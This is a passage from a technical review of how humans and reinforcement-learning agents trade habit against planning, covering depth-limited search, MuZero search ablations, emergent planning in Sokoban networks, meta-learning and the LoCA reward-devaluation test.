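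To test this idea, the researchers needed a task in which planning increases reward. In 1,000 simulations of the original two-step task, agents that planned more did not earn more, and among 197 people the correlation between planning and reward was 0.10, which was not significant. In a new version, each trial begins in one of two starting states, and both offer a choice between the same two destinations. Each destination gives a number of points that drifts over time. A planner that finds a high-scoring destination from one starting state can use this knowledge when it starts in the other, whereas a simple model-free learner has to learn about each starting state separately. In this version, the correlation between planning and reward was 0.55 among 184 people.

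Kool, Gershman and Cushman then varied the stakes in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (2017). At the start of each trial, participants learned whether the points would count once or five times. People planned more on high-stakes trials in the new task, but higher stakes made no difference in the original task.

Suppose planning earns a reward of 6 per trial in the new task, habit earns 5, and we subtract 1.5 for the effort of planning, whatever the stakes. At normal stakes, habit is better, by 5 to 4.5. At five times the stakes, planning is better, by 28.5 to 25. In the original task, both controllers earn the same reward, so habit is better at any stakes.

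Kool and colleagues say that the time-cost rule cannot readily explain the effect of stakes either, because it depends on uncertainty about stored values. This seems too strong, because if people multiply their stored values by the announced stakes, the value of perfect information also grows fivefold while the cost of time stays the same. In the S1 and S2 example, even a 20 per cent chance of a fall would then justify planning, since the expected gain would be 2.43. The result from the original task is harder to explain. Under the rule, planning reveals the exact value of each action, so people should plan more at high stakes in both tasks.

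Kool and colleagues also object that computing the value of planning takes effort, when the point is to avoid unnecessary effort. They suggest that people learn the average return of each controller by simple model-free learning and then use whichever has the higher value, which would make the decision about when to plan a kind of habit too.

### Planning a few steps ahead

Instead of choosing between controllers, an agent can search a few steps ahead and use stored values for everything beyond. With a search depth of k steps, the value of an action is

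Q(s, a) = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏ Q_habit(s′, a′)

The rewards r₀ to rₖ₋₁ are those the model predicts for the first k steps, s′ is the state reached after those steps, and a′ is the action with the highest stored value in s′. The agent acts purely from habit at a depth of zero and plans fully at a very large depth. With three actions available at each step, a three-step search covers only 27 sequences.

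In the S1 and S2 example, the stored value of S3 had already fallen to 0.9 when the agent faced the choice again, but the stored value of S1 was still 8.1. One step of search corrects this by valuing S1 at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and S2 at 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24. If the agent had only been told about the new reward, the stored value of S3 would still be 9 and the same search would value S1 at 8.1, so the agent would have to search all the way to the reward.

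Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, tested whether people plan in this way, using a two-step task with an extra stage. Participants made two choices in a row, each of which led to its usual destination 70 per cent of the time and to a rarer one otherwise. They ended in one of four final states. Only one of these held a reward, which stayed there for about five trials before moving. The best first choice after a reward depends on how far ahead the person plans:

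| Transitions before the reward | Full planning | One step, then stored values | Pure habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, then common | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Common, then rare | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare, then common | Switch | Switch | Repeat |
| Rare, then rare | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

A full planner tries to return to the final state that held the reward, while an agent that searches one step ahead tries to return to the middle state it passed through, because that state's stored values have just risen.

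One experiment gave fifteen people two seconds for each choice and another fifteen 0.7 seconds. The hurried group showed less full planning and relied more on one-step planning, the latter only after rewarded trials. Models that mixed full planning with one-step planning, without any pure habit, best fitted both groups' first choices. These fits do not support the later claim by Kool and colleagues that time pressure had made people purely habitual. At the second choice, where only one step remained, habit had an average weight of 0.37 in the unhurried group and 0.59 in the hurried one.

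People evidently used stored values and did not just stop searching early. The first two stages gave no reward, so a person who searched one step and ignored everything beyond it would have had no preference between the first two options. The evidence for an effect of time pressure is weaker. The groups were small, and the hurried group completed 500 trials compared with 350 for the other group, so extra practice may have contributed to its shallower planning.

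An agent can also use stored values to choose a goal, then plan how to reach it. Kool and colleagues give the example of a journalist who seeks interviews every day out of habit but has to plan how to reach each new person. In experiments by Cushman and Morris, participants who chose an action aimed at one destination sometimes landed somewhere else and received a reward there. They then became more likely to choose a different action aimed at the original destination, as if the reward had made them favor that goal. A person who chooses goals by habit could easily find a new route to a goal, but might keep pursuing it after it was no longer worthwhile.

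### Arbitration in artificial agents

Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, built an arbitrated controller called GEMS for a simulated person in 3D scenes. The agent's habits are pairs of a cue and an action, selected from 571 that the researchers collected from studies of human behaviour. A language model gives each habit a strength between 0 and 1. For planning, a language model proposes actions, predicts their consequences and scores how well these serve the current goal. The arbiter then chooses the action with the highest total:

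U = wQ + (1 − w)H

Here Q is the planned value on a scale from 0 to 1, H is the habit strength and w is the weight on planning, which falls when the simulated person is stressed, depleted or mentally overloaded. Suppose a habit has a strength of 0.8 and a planned value of 0.2, while an alternative has no habit strength and a planned value of 0.9. When w is 0.7, the alternative scores higher, at 0.63 to 0.38. If stress halves w to 0.35, the habit scores higher, at 0.59 to 0.32.

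GEMS computes a planned value for the habit as well as the alternatives, so its habits do not save any planning. They are meant to make the agent behave more like a person, and Bao and colleagues report that it was substantially more human-like in evaluations that included studies with 94 participants. An agent built to maximise reward would need a different arbiter, because it would have no reason to follow a habit that its planner had just scored as worse, unless the planner was unreliable.

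For a language-model agent, planning can mean writing out a plan before acting. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues studied this in *Learning When to Plan* (2026) using Crafter, a survival game in which the agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights off creatures. They define the benefit of a new plan as the expected improvement over continuing with the old one. The drawbacks are the text the agent has to write, any delay, and the instability that comes from changing course too often. Delay didn't matter here because the game waits for the agent.

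The table shows scores as a share of the maximum and the average amount of text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The larger model has 70 billion parameters and the smaller one has 8 billion.

| Model and training | When it plans | Score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, no training on the game | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Larger model, no training on the game | Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
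| Larger model, no training on the game | Always | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| Smaller model, reinforcement learning only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
| Smaller model, reinforcement learning only | When it chooses | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| Smaller model, imitation then reinforcement learning | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| Smaller model, imitation then reinforcement learning | When it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

Without training, the larger model gained almost nothing from planning at every step, although it wrote 69 times as much text as when it never planned. In a separate task that involved navigating a partly hidden network, the version that always planned retraced its steps most often. Paglieri and colleagues conclude that frequent replanning makes an agent keep switching plans. Instructions to plan only when necessary did not help much, because the models usually still planned at every step or not at all.

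The researchers therefore trained the smaller model to imitate 1,024 games played by the larger one, which had planned at intervals of between 2 and 12 steps. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, letting it begin any reply with a new plan. Early versions of this training penalised frequent planning, but the agents often stopped planning altogether, so the researchers removed the penalty. The final agent learned when to plan from the game's rewards. It outscored the larger model while writing 85 per cent less text than that model's best version. Without the imitation stage, agents that could choose when to plan did worse than agents that never planned.

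Paglieri and colleagues did not report a trained agent that always planned, so their results do not show how much of the gain came from choosing when to plan. The quality of the plans also mattered. When people wrote the plans, the trained agent collected diamonds, which it never did on its own. The best planning frequency also varied between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the network task when it planned rarely or never. All these models are much weaker than the leading agents of late 2026, which may need to plan more or less often.

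In another experiment, a penalty on the length of plans made the trained agents plan less but barely changed their scores. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that the agents had absorbed some of the planning into their weights. If so, practice had made written planning more like a habit. The researchers did not change the game after training, so it is unclear whether the agents that planned less were also less flexible.

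### When nothing has signalled a change

An arbitrator can fail by not consulting the planner when the planner would give the right answer. Suppose the stored value of S1 is 8.1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A true value below 3.24 would be almost ten standard deviations away, so the time-cost rule puts the gain from planning at practically zero. If someone tells the agent that S5 gives a reward of 1, the planner's model changes but the stored value and its standard deviation do not, so the agent goes to S1 without planning. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that verbal instructions can have this effect. The uncertainty rule has a similar weakness, because the new information does not raise the variance of the stored value.

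The reliability rule does better if the agent has experienced the change. When the agent expects 10 at S5 and receives 1, the large error lowers the habit-like controller's weight everywhere, including at S1. But if the agent then plays many more rounds from S3, the stored values of S3 and S5 become accurate, the errors disappear and the habit-like controller regains its weight, even though S1 still has its old value of 8.1. An agent that compares the rewards its controllers have earned may respond even more slowly, because planning earns nothing extra in a long stable period and the agent discovers that this has changed only after habit has started to lose reward.

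A designer can make the arbitrator respond directly to changes in the model. When the recorded reward at S5 changes, the agent could mark the stored values of S3 and S1 as doubtful and plan the next time it reaches either state. The agent could also plan at regular intervals, even when nothing seems wrong. Suppose that after each change the agent loses 2.43 per choice until it switches, and that it loses 1 each time it plans, which reveals the change. Without checks, the agent makes 11 bad choices before its stored value corrects itself, for a total loss of 26.7. If changes come once in 100 choices, the average loss is 0.27 per choice without checks and 0.21 with a check at every ninth choice, including the loss from planning. If changes are rarer than about once in 160 choices, the agent loses more by checking than it saves.

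That calculation assumes that the agent's usual option has become worse. If S3 and S4 swap destinations instead, an agent that always follows its stored values never discovers that S2 has improved. It loses 4.86 on every choice while the new arrangement lasts, so even an occasional check can be worthwhile.

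## How do planning and fast policies produce each other?

An arbitrator chooses between two controllers, one that acts from stored values and one that plans. In many artificial agents, one of these controllers produces the other. A planner can train a policy that later acts without it. Trial-and-error training can also produce a network that plans internally, even if it has no built-in planner.

### Practising inside a model

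Dyna, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1991, is a simple way to turn a model into stored values. After each real step, the agent updates its values and its model of transitions and rewards. It then uses the model to simulate more steps and applies the same value update to them. When it acts, it only looks up stored values. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, class this as background planning, as opposed to decision-time planning.

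In the S1 and S2 example, suppose someone tells a Dyna agent that the reward at S5 is now 1. The agent corrects the reward in its model, but its stored values are still 10 for S5, 9 for S3 and 8.1 for S1. It then simulates rounds from S1 through S3 to S5. With a learning rate of 0.1, it needs 34 of these rounds before it prefers S2. An agent without a model would need the same 34 rounds in the real environment and would lose reward on every one.

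Whether the Dyna agent passes a devaluation test therefore depends on how much it simulates before choosing. After ten rounds of simulation, it still values S1 at 7.6 and goes there. If an experimenter gave it more time to simulate between learning of the devaluation and choosing, the same agent would pass the test and be called flexible.

### Copying the results of a search

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind published in 2018 for chess, shogi and Go, trains its policy differently. Before each move, it builds a tree of possible continuations. It repeatedly walks down this tree from the current position, favouring moves that have turned out well so far, moves with a high probability under its policy network, and moves it has rarely tried. When it reaches an unexplored move, it adds the resulting position to the tree, estimates that position's value with a network, and uses the estimate to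 update the average value of every move on the path. After a fixed number of walks, it counts how often it tried each move from the current position.

These counts become the training target for the policy network:

π̂(a) ∝ N(a)^(1/τ)

N(a) is the number of visits to move a, and τ is a temperature that controls how strongly the target favours the most visited move. Suppose an agent's untrained policy gives S1 and S2 a probability of 50 per cent each. In a search of 50 walks, S1 leads to more reward and gets 45 visits. With τ = 1, the network learns to choose S1 90 per cent of the time. With τ = 0.5, the visit counts are squared, so the target for S1 is 45² / (45² + 5²), or 98.8 per cent.

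The search usually chooses better than the network because it has checked some of the consequences, so the network improves by copying it. The improved network then directs the next search towards more promising moves. Researchers call this loop expert iteration (*Finding the Time to Think*, 2026). AlphaZero needs a perfect simulator, such as the rules of chess, but its successor MuZero learns a model instead. This model works on a compact internal state and is trained only to predict future rewards, values and policies, not what the agent will see.

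The trained policy network is a compiled plan that stores the search's conclusion, "go to S1", but not the reason for it, which was the reward of 10 at S5. If that reward falls to 1, the network still gives S1 a probability of 90 per cent, so an agent that runs the network alone will behave like the temporal-difference learner. A search corrects the choice only if the model includes the new reward and the search reaches S5, as with any planner of limited depth. The old policy also directs most of the search to S1, although in a problem this small the search would still try S2.

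The agent can update a compiled plan by the same process that created it. MuZero Reanalyze runs new searches on stored situations and trains the network on the results. With a correct reward model, this would revise the policy without new experience, much as simulated steps do in Dyna.

### What did search contribute to MuZero?

In 2020, Hamrick and colleagues separated the uses of search in MuZero by removing them one at a time. They ran the tests on eight tasks, including two Atari games, Sokoban (a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets), Go on a 9 × 9 board and the control of three simulated bodies. They scaled the scores so that an untrained network gets 0 and the full MuZero gets 100.

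| How the agent uses search | Median score |
|---|---|
| One-step lookahead for training targets, no tree search | 46.7 |
| Tree search for training targets only | 68.5 |
| Tree search for choosing actions during training only | 66.7 |
| Both of these, but no search after training | 90.3 |
| Both of these, and search after training | 100 |

Search helped mostly during training, by providing better targets to learn from and by letting the agent collect better data when it acted on its searches. Once trained, the policy did not need search in most tasks. The main exceptions were Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum.

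Training with a search tree limited to two steps also produced a reasonably good policy, even in Sokoban and Go. Very large searches were often harmful. Trained agents that ran 625 simulations per move scored a median of 4.7 points below the standard version, possibly because errors in the learned model built up.

Search helped little after training, but these figures come from the tasks the agents had trained on, where a compiled plan should work well. Search might help more after a change. To test this, Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simple version of Pac-Man and tested them on new ones. Search with the learned model helped only very slightly, and performance fell sharply beyond 125 simulations. Search with the game's own simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but they still scored far below agents trained directly on the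 new mazes.

A perfect model did not solve the problem because the search also depends on the value and policy networks, which had learned from the old mazes. Replacing MuZero's search with one that tries every action equally made performance collapse, even with the perfect model. The value network was unreliable for actions that the policy rarely took, and the new search kept encountering those errors. MuZero's usual search avoids many of them by staying close to what the policy would do, but this also keeps it close to old behaviour.

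The layout of the mazes changed but the reward did not, so this is evidence about one kind of flexibility, in agents from 2020 with fairly small search budgets.

### When search makes a policy worse

Later work supports the idea that value errors limit search. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start with a case in which the model and the values are perfect. An agent has ten actions at each step, and only one of them moves it along a chain to a reward. After any other action, it can no longer reach the reward. If it samples 1,000 random sequences of three actions, it has a 63 per cent chance of finding the correct one. If it samples 1,000 sequences of ten actions, the chance is about one in ten million. Following the perfect values one step at a time would always reach the reward.

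Adding search to MR.Q lowered its performance in 16 of 17 simulated control tasks. MR.Q learns to predict the next state in order to build a useful internal representation, but it normally acts without looking ahead. The search sampled three-step action sequences, scored them with the model and the value network, and took the first action of a good sequence. The same search improved another method, TD-MPC2, in most of the 17 tasks, although the two methods' models were about equally accurate.

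Chang and colleagues trace the harm to overestimated values. The agent collects data with the actions that the search selects, but the value update assumes that the policy network will choose the next action. The value network therefore has to estimate the values of actions that are missing from its data. Some of these estimates are too high, and a search for the highest value will find them. Their method, MRS.Q, trains ten value networks and always uses the lowest estimate. The table shows average scores. The two HumanoidBench columns share a scale, and each of the other benchmarks has its own.

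| Method | Gym | DeepMind Control | HumanoidBench without hands | HumanoidBench with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with search | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Cautious value estimates help. Going back to two value networks lowered MRS.Q's score by 0.63 on Gym and 0.40 on the tasks with hands. On DeepMind Control, however, the agent without search still did slightly better than MRS.Q.

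Chang and colleagues also question whether a policy should copy its search. They found that the actions selected by the search change much faster during training than those of the policy network, so a policy trained to copy them has a target that keeps changing. MRS.Q outscored three methods that train the policy to stay close to the search on Gym and HumanoidBench, but two of the three did better on DeepMind Control. Those three methods build on TD-MPC2, which already scores much lower than MR.Q on Gym, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of copying.

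### Plans inside a model-free network

In 2019 Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network called DRC to play Sokoban without giving it a model or a search procedure. A player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. DRC still did well, and it solved more levels when it had to wait before its first move. This behaviour looked like planning, but a large set of learned rules of thumb might also have produced it.

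Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside such a network. Their agent trained on 250 million steps and solved 97.3 per cent of new levels. Its internal state has three layers, each a grid with the same shape as the board and 32 numbers for each square. Before every move, the agent updates this state three times, and each update is called a "tick".

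Linear probes are simple classifiers that read one piece of information from a network's activity. Using only the activity for a single square, one probe predicted whether the agent would push a box off that square later in the episode, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would step onto the square, and from where. Both did far better than probes given the board instead. Probes for the agent's action two, five or ten steps ahead did poorly, so the network seems to store its plan as a map of routes rather than a list of moves.

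The researchers drew the probes' predictions on the board after each tick and saw routes form. Some grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, often several at once. In one level, the predicted routes at first took two boxes to the same target. One box could reach only that target, and over the next ticks the network redirected the other.

To test whether this predictive activity affects behaviour, Bush and colleagues changed it. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route. They added the pattern of activity that a probe associated with "the agent will never step here" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for stepping onto a square to the start of the long route. The agent then solved the level by the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer they changed. With patterns from untrained probes,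 it did so in only 28 to 34 per cent. Similar changes intended to redirect a box succeeded in 56 to 81 per cent of cases, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for untrained probes.

Extra time improved the plans. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 more ticks, the routes in its activity matched its later behaviour more and more closely. Waiting also helped in levels where the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent will need later. With a corridor two squares long, the agent solved at least half of these levels without waiting. With a corridor of 14 squares, it needed three steps of waiting to do the same, as one would expect if a search worked backward from the far end.

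*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism in another DRC network. Parts of the network's internal state hold the planned direction of movement for each square. Some of the weights between these parts extend a route by one square in that direction. These weights amount to a piece of a transition model because they capture where a push moves a box. At a wall, the activity turns negative, and this spreads back along the route and erases it, so another route can take over. When the researchers multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, an agent trained on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 board.

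Together, the probes, the interventions and the analysis of the weights are strong evidence that model-free training produced planning here. It may not do so everywhere, because Sokoban suits this network unusually well. The network's internal grid matches the board, and boxes and targets are obvious places to begin a search. Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs of planning in a more ordinary network and in a Pac-Man-like game, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

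Bush and colleagues also changed levels during play. In five examples, a new wall blocked the agent's planned route, and each time it found another. In five more, a wall disappeared and opened a shorter route. Although this route was in plain view, the agent switched to it in only three. These examples are illustrations, so the counts are not success rates. They suspect that the network treats some routes as finished and stops searching. If so, it shares a weakness with the simple learner in the S1 and S2 example, which reacts when its usual option gets worse but can miss an improvement elsewhere.

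A change in reward would be even harder for the agent to handle, because its only input is the board. If boxes on targets began to lose points, an agent with fixed weights could not detect the change. It would keep pursuing the same goal as if by habit, even though it plans its routes to the targets flexibly.

### Adapting without changing weights

An agent with fixed weights can respond to new rewards if it receives those rewards as input. In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent trains on many related tasks so that it learns how to adapt to the next one. A common version uses a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) describes how the network receives its latest action and reward along with the new state of the environment. Standard model-free training slowly adjusts the weights over many tasks. Within a task,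 the weights can stay fixed while the internal state stores what the agent has learned so far.

Suppose such an agent trains on thousands of versions of the S1 and S2 problem, with different rewards at S5 and S6. The experimenter then freezes its weights and lets it collect a reward of 10 at S5 for a while, then starts it at S3 for a few rounds with the reward at S5 reduced to 1. If training included changes like this, the agent can go straight to S2 the next time it has the choice. It then passes the devaluation test, even though its training was model-free. If the reward at S5 had always been 10 in training, the network would not have been trained to track it.

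*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) tested a recurrent agent of this kind on a version of the two-step task in which planning earns more reward than in the original. The agent was trained with an actor-critic method, which is model-free, but its choices were model-based by the usual analysis.

An agent can behave this way without computing consequences when it chooses. A network that remembers the last trial could learn four fixed responses, such as "after a reward in Y, choose B" and "after no reward in Y, choose A". These produce the model-based pattern as long as B usually leads to Y. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) proposes, more generally, that the agent uses recent observations to infer which of its training tasks it is facing, then acts as it has learned to act in that task.

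On this account, adaptation should fail when the new task lies outside the training set. For example, in the same work, an agent that had not trained on navigating backwards could not do so because it could not correctly infer the task. Memory also limits adaptation. *Been There, Done That* (2018) gave a recurrent agent a store of past episodes and tested it on a two-step task in which a cue could point back to one of them. This agent earned more reward than one without the store.

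The brain may divide the work in a similar way. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes an experiment in which the better of two options kept changing. Improvement across sessions depended on changes in the connections between neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, while adaptation within a session depended on ongoing activity there.

### When is it worth learning to think?

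The Sokoban network plans during the computation before each move and cannot control how long that computation lasts. A language model that writes out its reasoning can choose at every step to keep reasoning or to answer. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) ask when reward alone would teach an agent to think in this sense. They define thinking as an action that earns no reward and does not change the world, but leads the agent to act better afterwards.

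In their formal model, the agent has a thought state, written z here, alongside the state of the world, s. Its policy depends on both, so it can behave differently in the same situation after a thought. The values of the two kinds of action are

acting: r + γV(s′, z)

thinking: γV(s, z′)

Acting earns a reward r and moves the world to state s′, while thinking earns no reward and changes only the thought state, to z′. Thinking also delays later rewards by one step, which multiplies their value by the discount factor γ. If the policy that follows the thought is worth 5 and γ is 0.9, thinking is worth 4.5, and training will favour it only if every available action is worth less than that.

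Thinking helps only if the agent already has a better policy to switch to. Hanna and Corrado illustrate this with a corridor of ten positions and two thought states. At first, the agent walks away from the goal in one thought state and towards it in the other. After one round of improvement, it has learned to think first, by switching thought states, and then walk to the goal. After four rounds, it walks directly when it starts near the goal but still thinks first when it starts far away. After ten rounds, it never thinks. They prove more generally that the best possible policy in their model never thinks, because it can immediately take the action it would have taken after thinking.

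Language models learn many ways of responding before any reinforcement learning begins, so they may already contain better policies that thoughts could activate. Hanna and Corrado asked 11 open models to add five four-digit numbers, with and without intermediate steps in the prompt. The steps raised accuracy in every model, from 5 to 96 per cent in one with 7 billion parameters. But the researchers wrote the steps, including the correct partial sums, so the model had only one addition left to do. The test shows that good intermediate text makes a correct answer more likely, as the theory requires, but not that the models would produce such text without help.

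Their toy experiment does let the agent produce its own thoughts. In a 5 × 5 grid, a transformer network first learned by imitation to go to the lower right corner after the symbol A and to the upper left corner after B. The agent it imitated changed symbols at random. The researchers then rewarded the network only for visiting the lower right corner and then the upper left, a task it had never practised. At any step, the network could output A or B itself as a thought, which had no effect on the grid.

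The pretrained agent that could output symbols learned much faster than the others. It learned to output A, walk to the lower right corner, output B and walk to the upper left. Agents without pretraining never learned the task, whether or not they could output symbols. A pretrained agent that could not output symbols still learned the task because its own movements could act as cues, but it learned slowly. For example, after two or three steps down, it tended to continue to the lower right corner.

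The result fits experiments by Paglieri and colleagues, in which a small language model gained from planning in Crafter only if it had first imitated a larger model's plans. But the thoughts in the toy grid are much simpler than plans. The agent has learned which stored routine to start and when, which could itself be a habit. It does not compare the consequences of A and B. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the agent would think of new symbols without more training if the reward moved to a different pair of corners.

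The proof that the best policy never thinks also suggests how thinking could disappear with practice, as the policy learns to directly take the actions that thoughts used to lead to. The toy agent never stopped thinking, but the share of its steps spent on thoughts fell from about 30 to 15 per cent, roughly the two thoughts per episode that it needed. A network with limited capacity may never be able to store the right action for every situation, in which case thoughts will remain useful.

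The training algorithm alone does not show whether an agent's behaviour is habit-like. MuZero's policy network learns from a planner but keeps making the same choice after a reward changes. The Sokoban agent can find a way around a new wall even though its training was model-free. A test should give either agent the same search budget or waiting time that it will have when it is used.

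## Do agents with learned world models adapt when rewards change?

A world model is a learned network that predicts rewards and future states, or summaries of those states. An agent with one should be able to pass a devaluation test, because once the model includes a lower reward, planning can revise every choice that leads to it. But researchers usually judge these agents by how quickly they learn a single fixed task, and an agent can do well at that without ever revising its choices after a reward changes. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei et al., 2020) therefore introduced a devaluation test for machines, called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA).

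### How the LoCA test works

The environment has two terminal states, T1 and T2, at opposite ends, and no other state gives a reward. At first, T1 gives a reward of 4 and T2 gives a reward of 2. Then the reward at T1 drops to 1. The agent can discover this change only from a small zone around T1, which it cannot leave without ending the episode.

| Phase | T1 pays | T2 pays | Where training episodes start |
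|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | Anywhere |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Only in the zone around T1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Anywhere |

By the end of phase 2, an agent with flexible control should head for T2 from everywhere outside the zone, even though it has not been there since the rewards changed. Keeping the agent in the zone serves the same purpose as removing the lever in the rat experiments. The experimenters also freeze all learning while they measure performance, so the agent cannot correct itself.

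Changing one reward changes the best action almost everywhere. One environment in the 2020 study was a grid 25 squares long, with a discount factor of 0.97. Since 0.97²³ is just under one half, a reward of 4 is worth more than a reward of 2 unless it is at least 23 steps further away. Before the change, the agent should therefore go to T1 from nearly every square. Afterwards, T2's reward is twice T1's, so the agent should go to T2 from nearly every square outside the zone.

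In the original version, van Seijen and colleagues measured performance in phase 3. At regular intervals they started the agent about halfway between the two ends and recorded f, the fraction of episodes in which it reached T2 within a time limit. The score, called the LoCA regret, is

regret = Σ (1 − f) × (training steps between measurements)

An agent that succeeds half the time for the first 2,000 steps and every time after that has a regret of 1,000. An ideal planner has a regret of zero because it heads for T2 from the start of phase 3.

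In the grid, a planner that recomputed all its values at every step had zero regret, even when it learned its model ten times more slowly or when irrelevant information made the state space five times larger. Sarsa, a model-free method similar to Q-learning, had a regret of about 14,900. Without the first two phases, Sarsa and the planner with the larger state space learned the new task about equally slowly, with regrets of 30,090 and 32,980, so ordinary learning speed would not have shown which of them could plan.

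### From a score to a verdict

Two years later, *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) replaced the regret with a yes-or-no judgment of whether an agent adapts. The regret depended on arbitrary choices, such as the time limit and the exact starting area. In an environment with random transitions, even an agent with the best possible policy sometimes ends up at the wrong terminal state. More seriously, the regret measures relearning in phase 3, when the agent can again gather experience everywhere, and model-free agents can relearn this way too. If two agents have regrets of 2,000 and 6,000, neither adapted in phase 2, and the difference may only reflect how well they explore.

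The 2022 version compares the agent's average return with that of the best policy in every phase, usually from starting points throughout the environment. An agent is adaptive if it gets close to the best return in phase 1 and, after enough training in the zone, in phase 2. It is non-adaptive if it does so only in phase 1. If it fails in phase 1, the test is inconclusive. Phase 3 is now used only to check for other explanations. An agent that still does badly there may be unable to learn the new task, for instance because its learning rate has shrunk over time.

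The verdict does not depend on how quickly the agent adapts. An agent can pass even if its policy changes only after hundreds of thousands of steps in the zone, so a pass is weaker evidence of flexible control than a correct first choice right after the rewards change.

### Three planners, only one of which adapts

Small differences in how an agent plans can decide the verdict. Wan and colleagues showed this with three agents that stored their models and values in tables. The agents moved through a grid in which a quarter of their actions had a random effect. After every real step, each agent used its model to update the value of one state:

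- The first agent had a model that predicted one step ahead, and it updated a randomly chosen state.
- The second agent had the same kind of model but updated the state it was currently in.
- The third agent updated a randomly chosen state, but its model predicted two steps ahead.

All three agents learned about equally fast in phase 1 and found the best policy. In phase 2, only the agent with the one-step model and random updates found the best policy.

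The agent that updates only the value of its current state never leaves the zone in phase 2, so it never revises values outside the zone. Its model contains the new reward, but the agent does not use the model to update the values of states where that reward matters for its choices.

The two-step model fails for a different reason. Its inputs include the first action but not the second, so its prediction depends on what the agent usually did next. By the end of phase 1, the agent usually walked towards T1, so after a step towards T2 it usually stepped back. The model therefore predicts that a step towards T2 will leave the agent roughly where it started. The agent has trouble finding a route to T2 with this model, however many values it updates.

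In 2020, van Seijen and colleagues had already measured how much harm such models do, using agents that updated only their current state:

| How far ahead the model predicts | Regret when learning the new task from scratch | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 42,980 | 1,680 |
| Two steps | 40,250 | 24,870 |
| Five steps | 34,510 | 34,770 |

Agents that predicted further ahead learned a single task faster but were much worse at adapting when rewards changed. The five-step model learned fastest, so choosing a model by learning speed alone would have meant choosing one that adapted poorly.

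In the 2022 comparison, Sarsa did not adapt in phase 2, but it earned more than either of the two planners that also failed. It still went to T1 and collected the reward of 1, while the planners mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. The planner that updated its current state probably did this because values inside the zone had fallen while those just outside were still high, so it approached the zone and then turned back. An agent with partly revised values can evidently do worse than one with an intact habit. Ranking the agents by reward would have made Sarsa look more adaptive than these planners, which is a reason to compare each agent with the best policy instead of with other agents.

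### MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2

The first large agent tested was MuZero, which searches with a learned model before each action. Van Seijen and colleagues used Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. T1 was the top of the hill, and T2 was the bottom of the valley, where the car had to come almost to rest. MuZero's regret ranged from 2,240 to 6,120 across the six settings in the published results, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa, a model-free method. MuZero therefore recovered faster than Sarsa but did not adapt in phase 2 as an ideal planner would. Increasing the search from 50 to 100 simulations per step made little difference.

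PlaNet uses its world model to search for a good sequence of actions each time it chooses an action. It could not solve Mountain Car in the first place, so it received no score in 2020. Wan's team later tested it on a simulated two-joint arm, seen through a low-resolution camera, with targets in opposite corners as T1 and T2. They also tested DreamerV2, which uses its world model to train a policy on imagined experience and then acts from that policy. Neither agent adapted in phase 2 with any of the settings tried.

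PlaNet and DreamerV2 both failed while planning with a world model that had become wrong. The failure did not depend on when they planned, since PlaNet plans when it chooses an action and DreamerV2 plans beforehand.

### Why the agents failed

Wan and colleagues identify four causes of failure. The grid agents illustrate two of them: updating values only where the agent is, and using a model that depends on the old policy. Wan and colleagues believe a version of the first is partly responsible for MuZero's result. MuZero stores the value estimates from its searches and later uses them as training targets. In phase 2 it continues to train on stored episodes from outside the zone, but their targets still come from searches it ran when T1 gave a reward of 4.

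Repeating the searches, as MuZero Reanalyze does, would replace these estimates. But the training targets also include the rewards that the agent received in the stored episodes, and some of those are old rewards of 4, so new searches alone might not be enough.

The other two causes concern the data that train the world model. PlaNet and DreamerV2 store their experience in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. With a large buffer, the old data interfere with the new. A network that sees both rewards for T1 will learn something close to their average. If a share p of the samples from T1 are old, that average is

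4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

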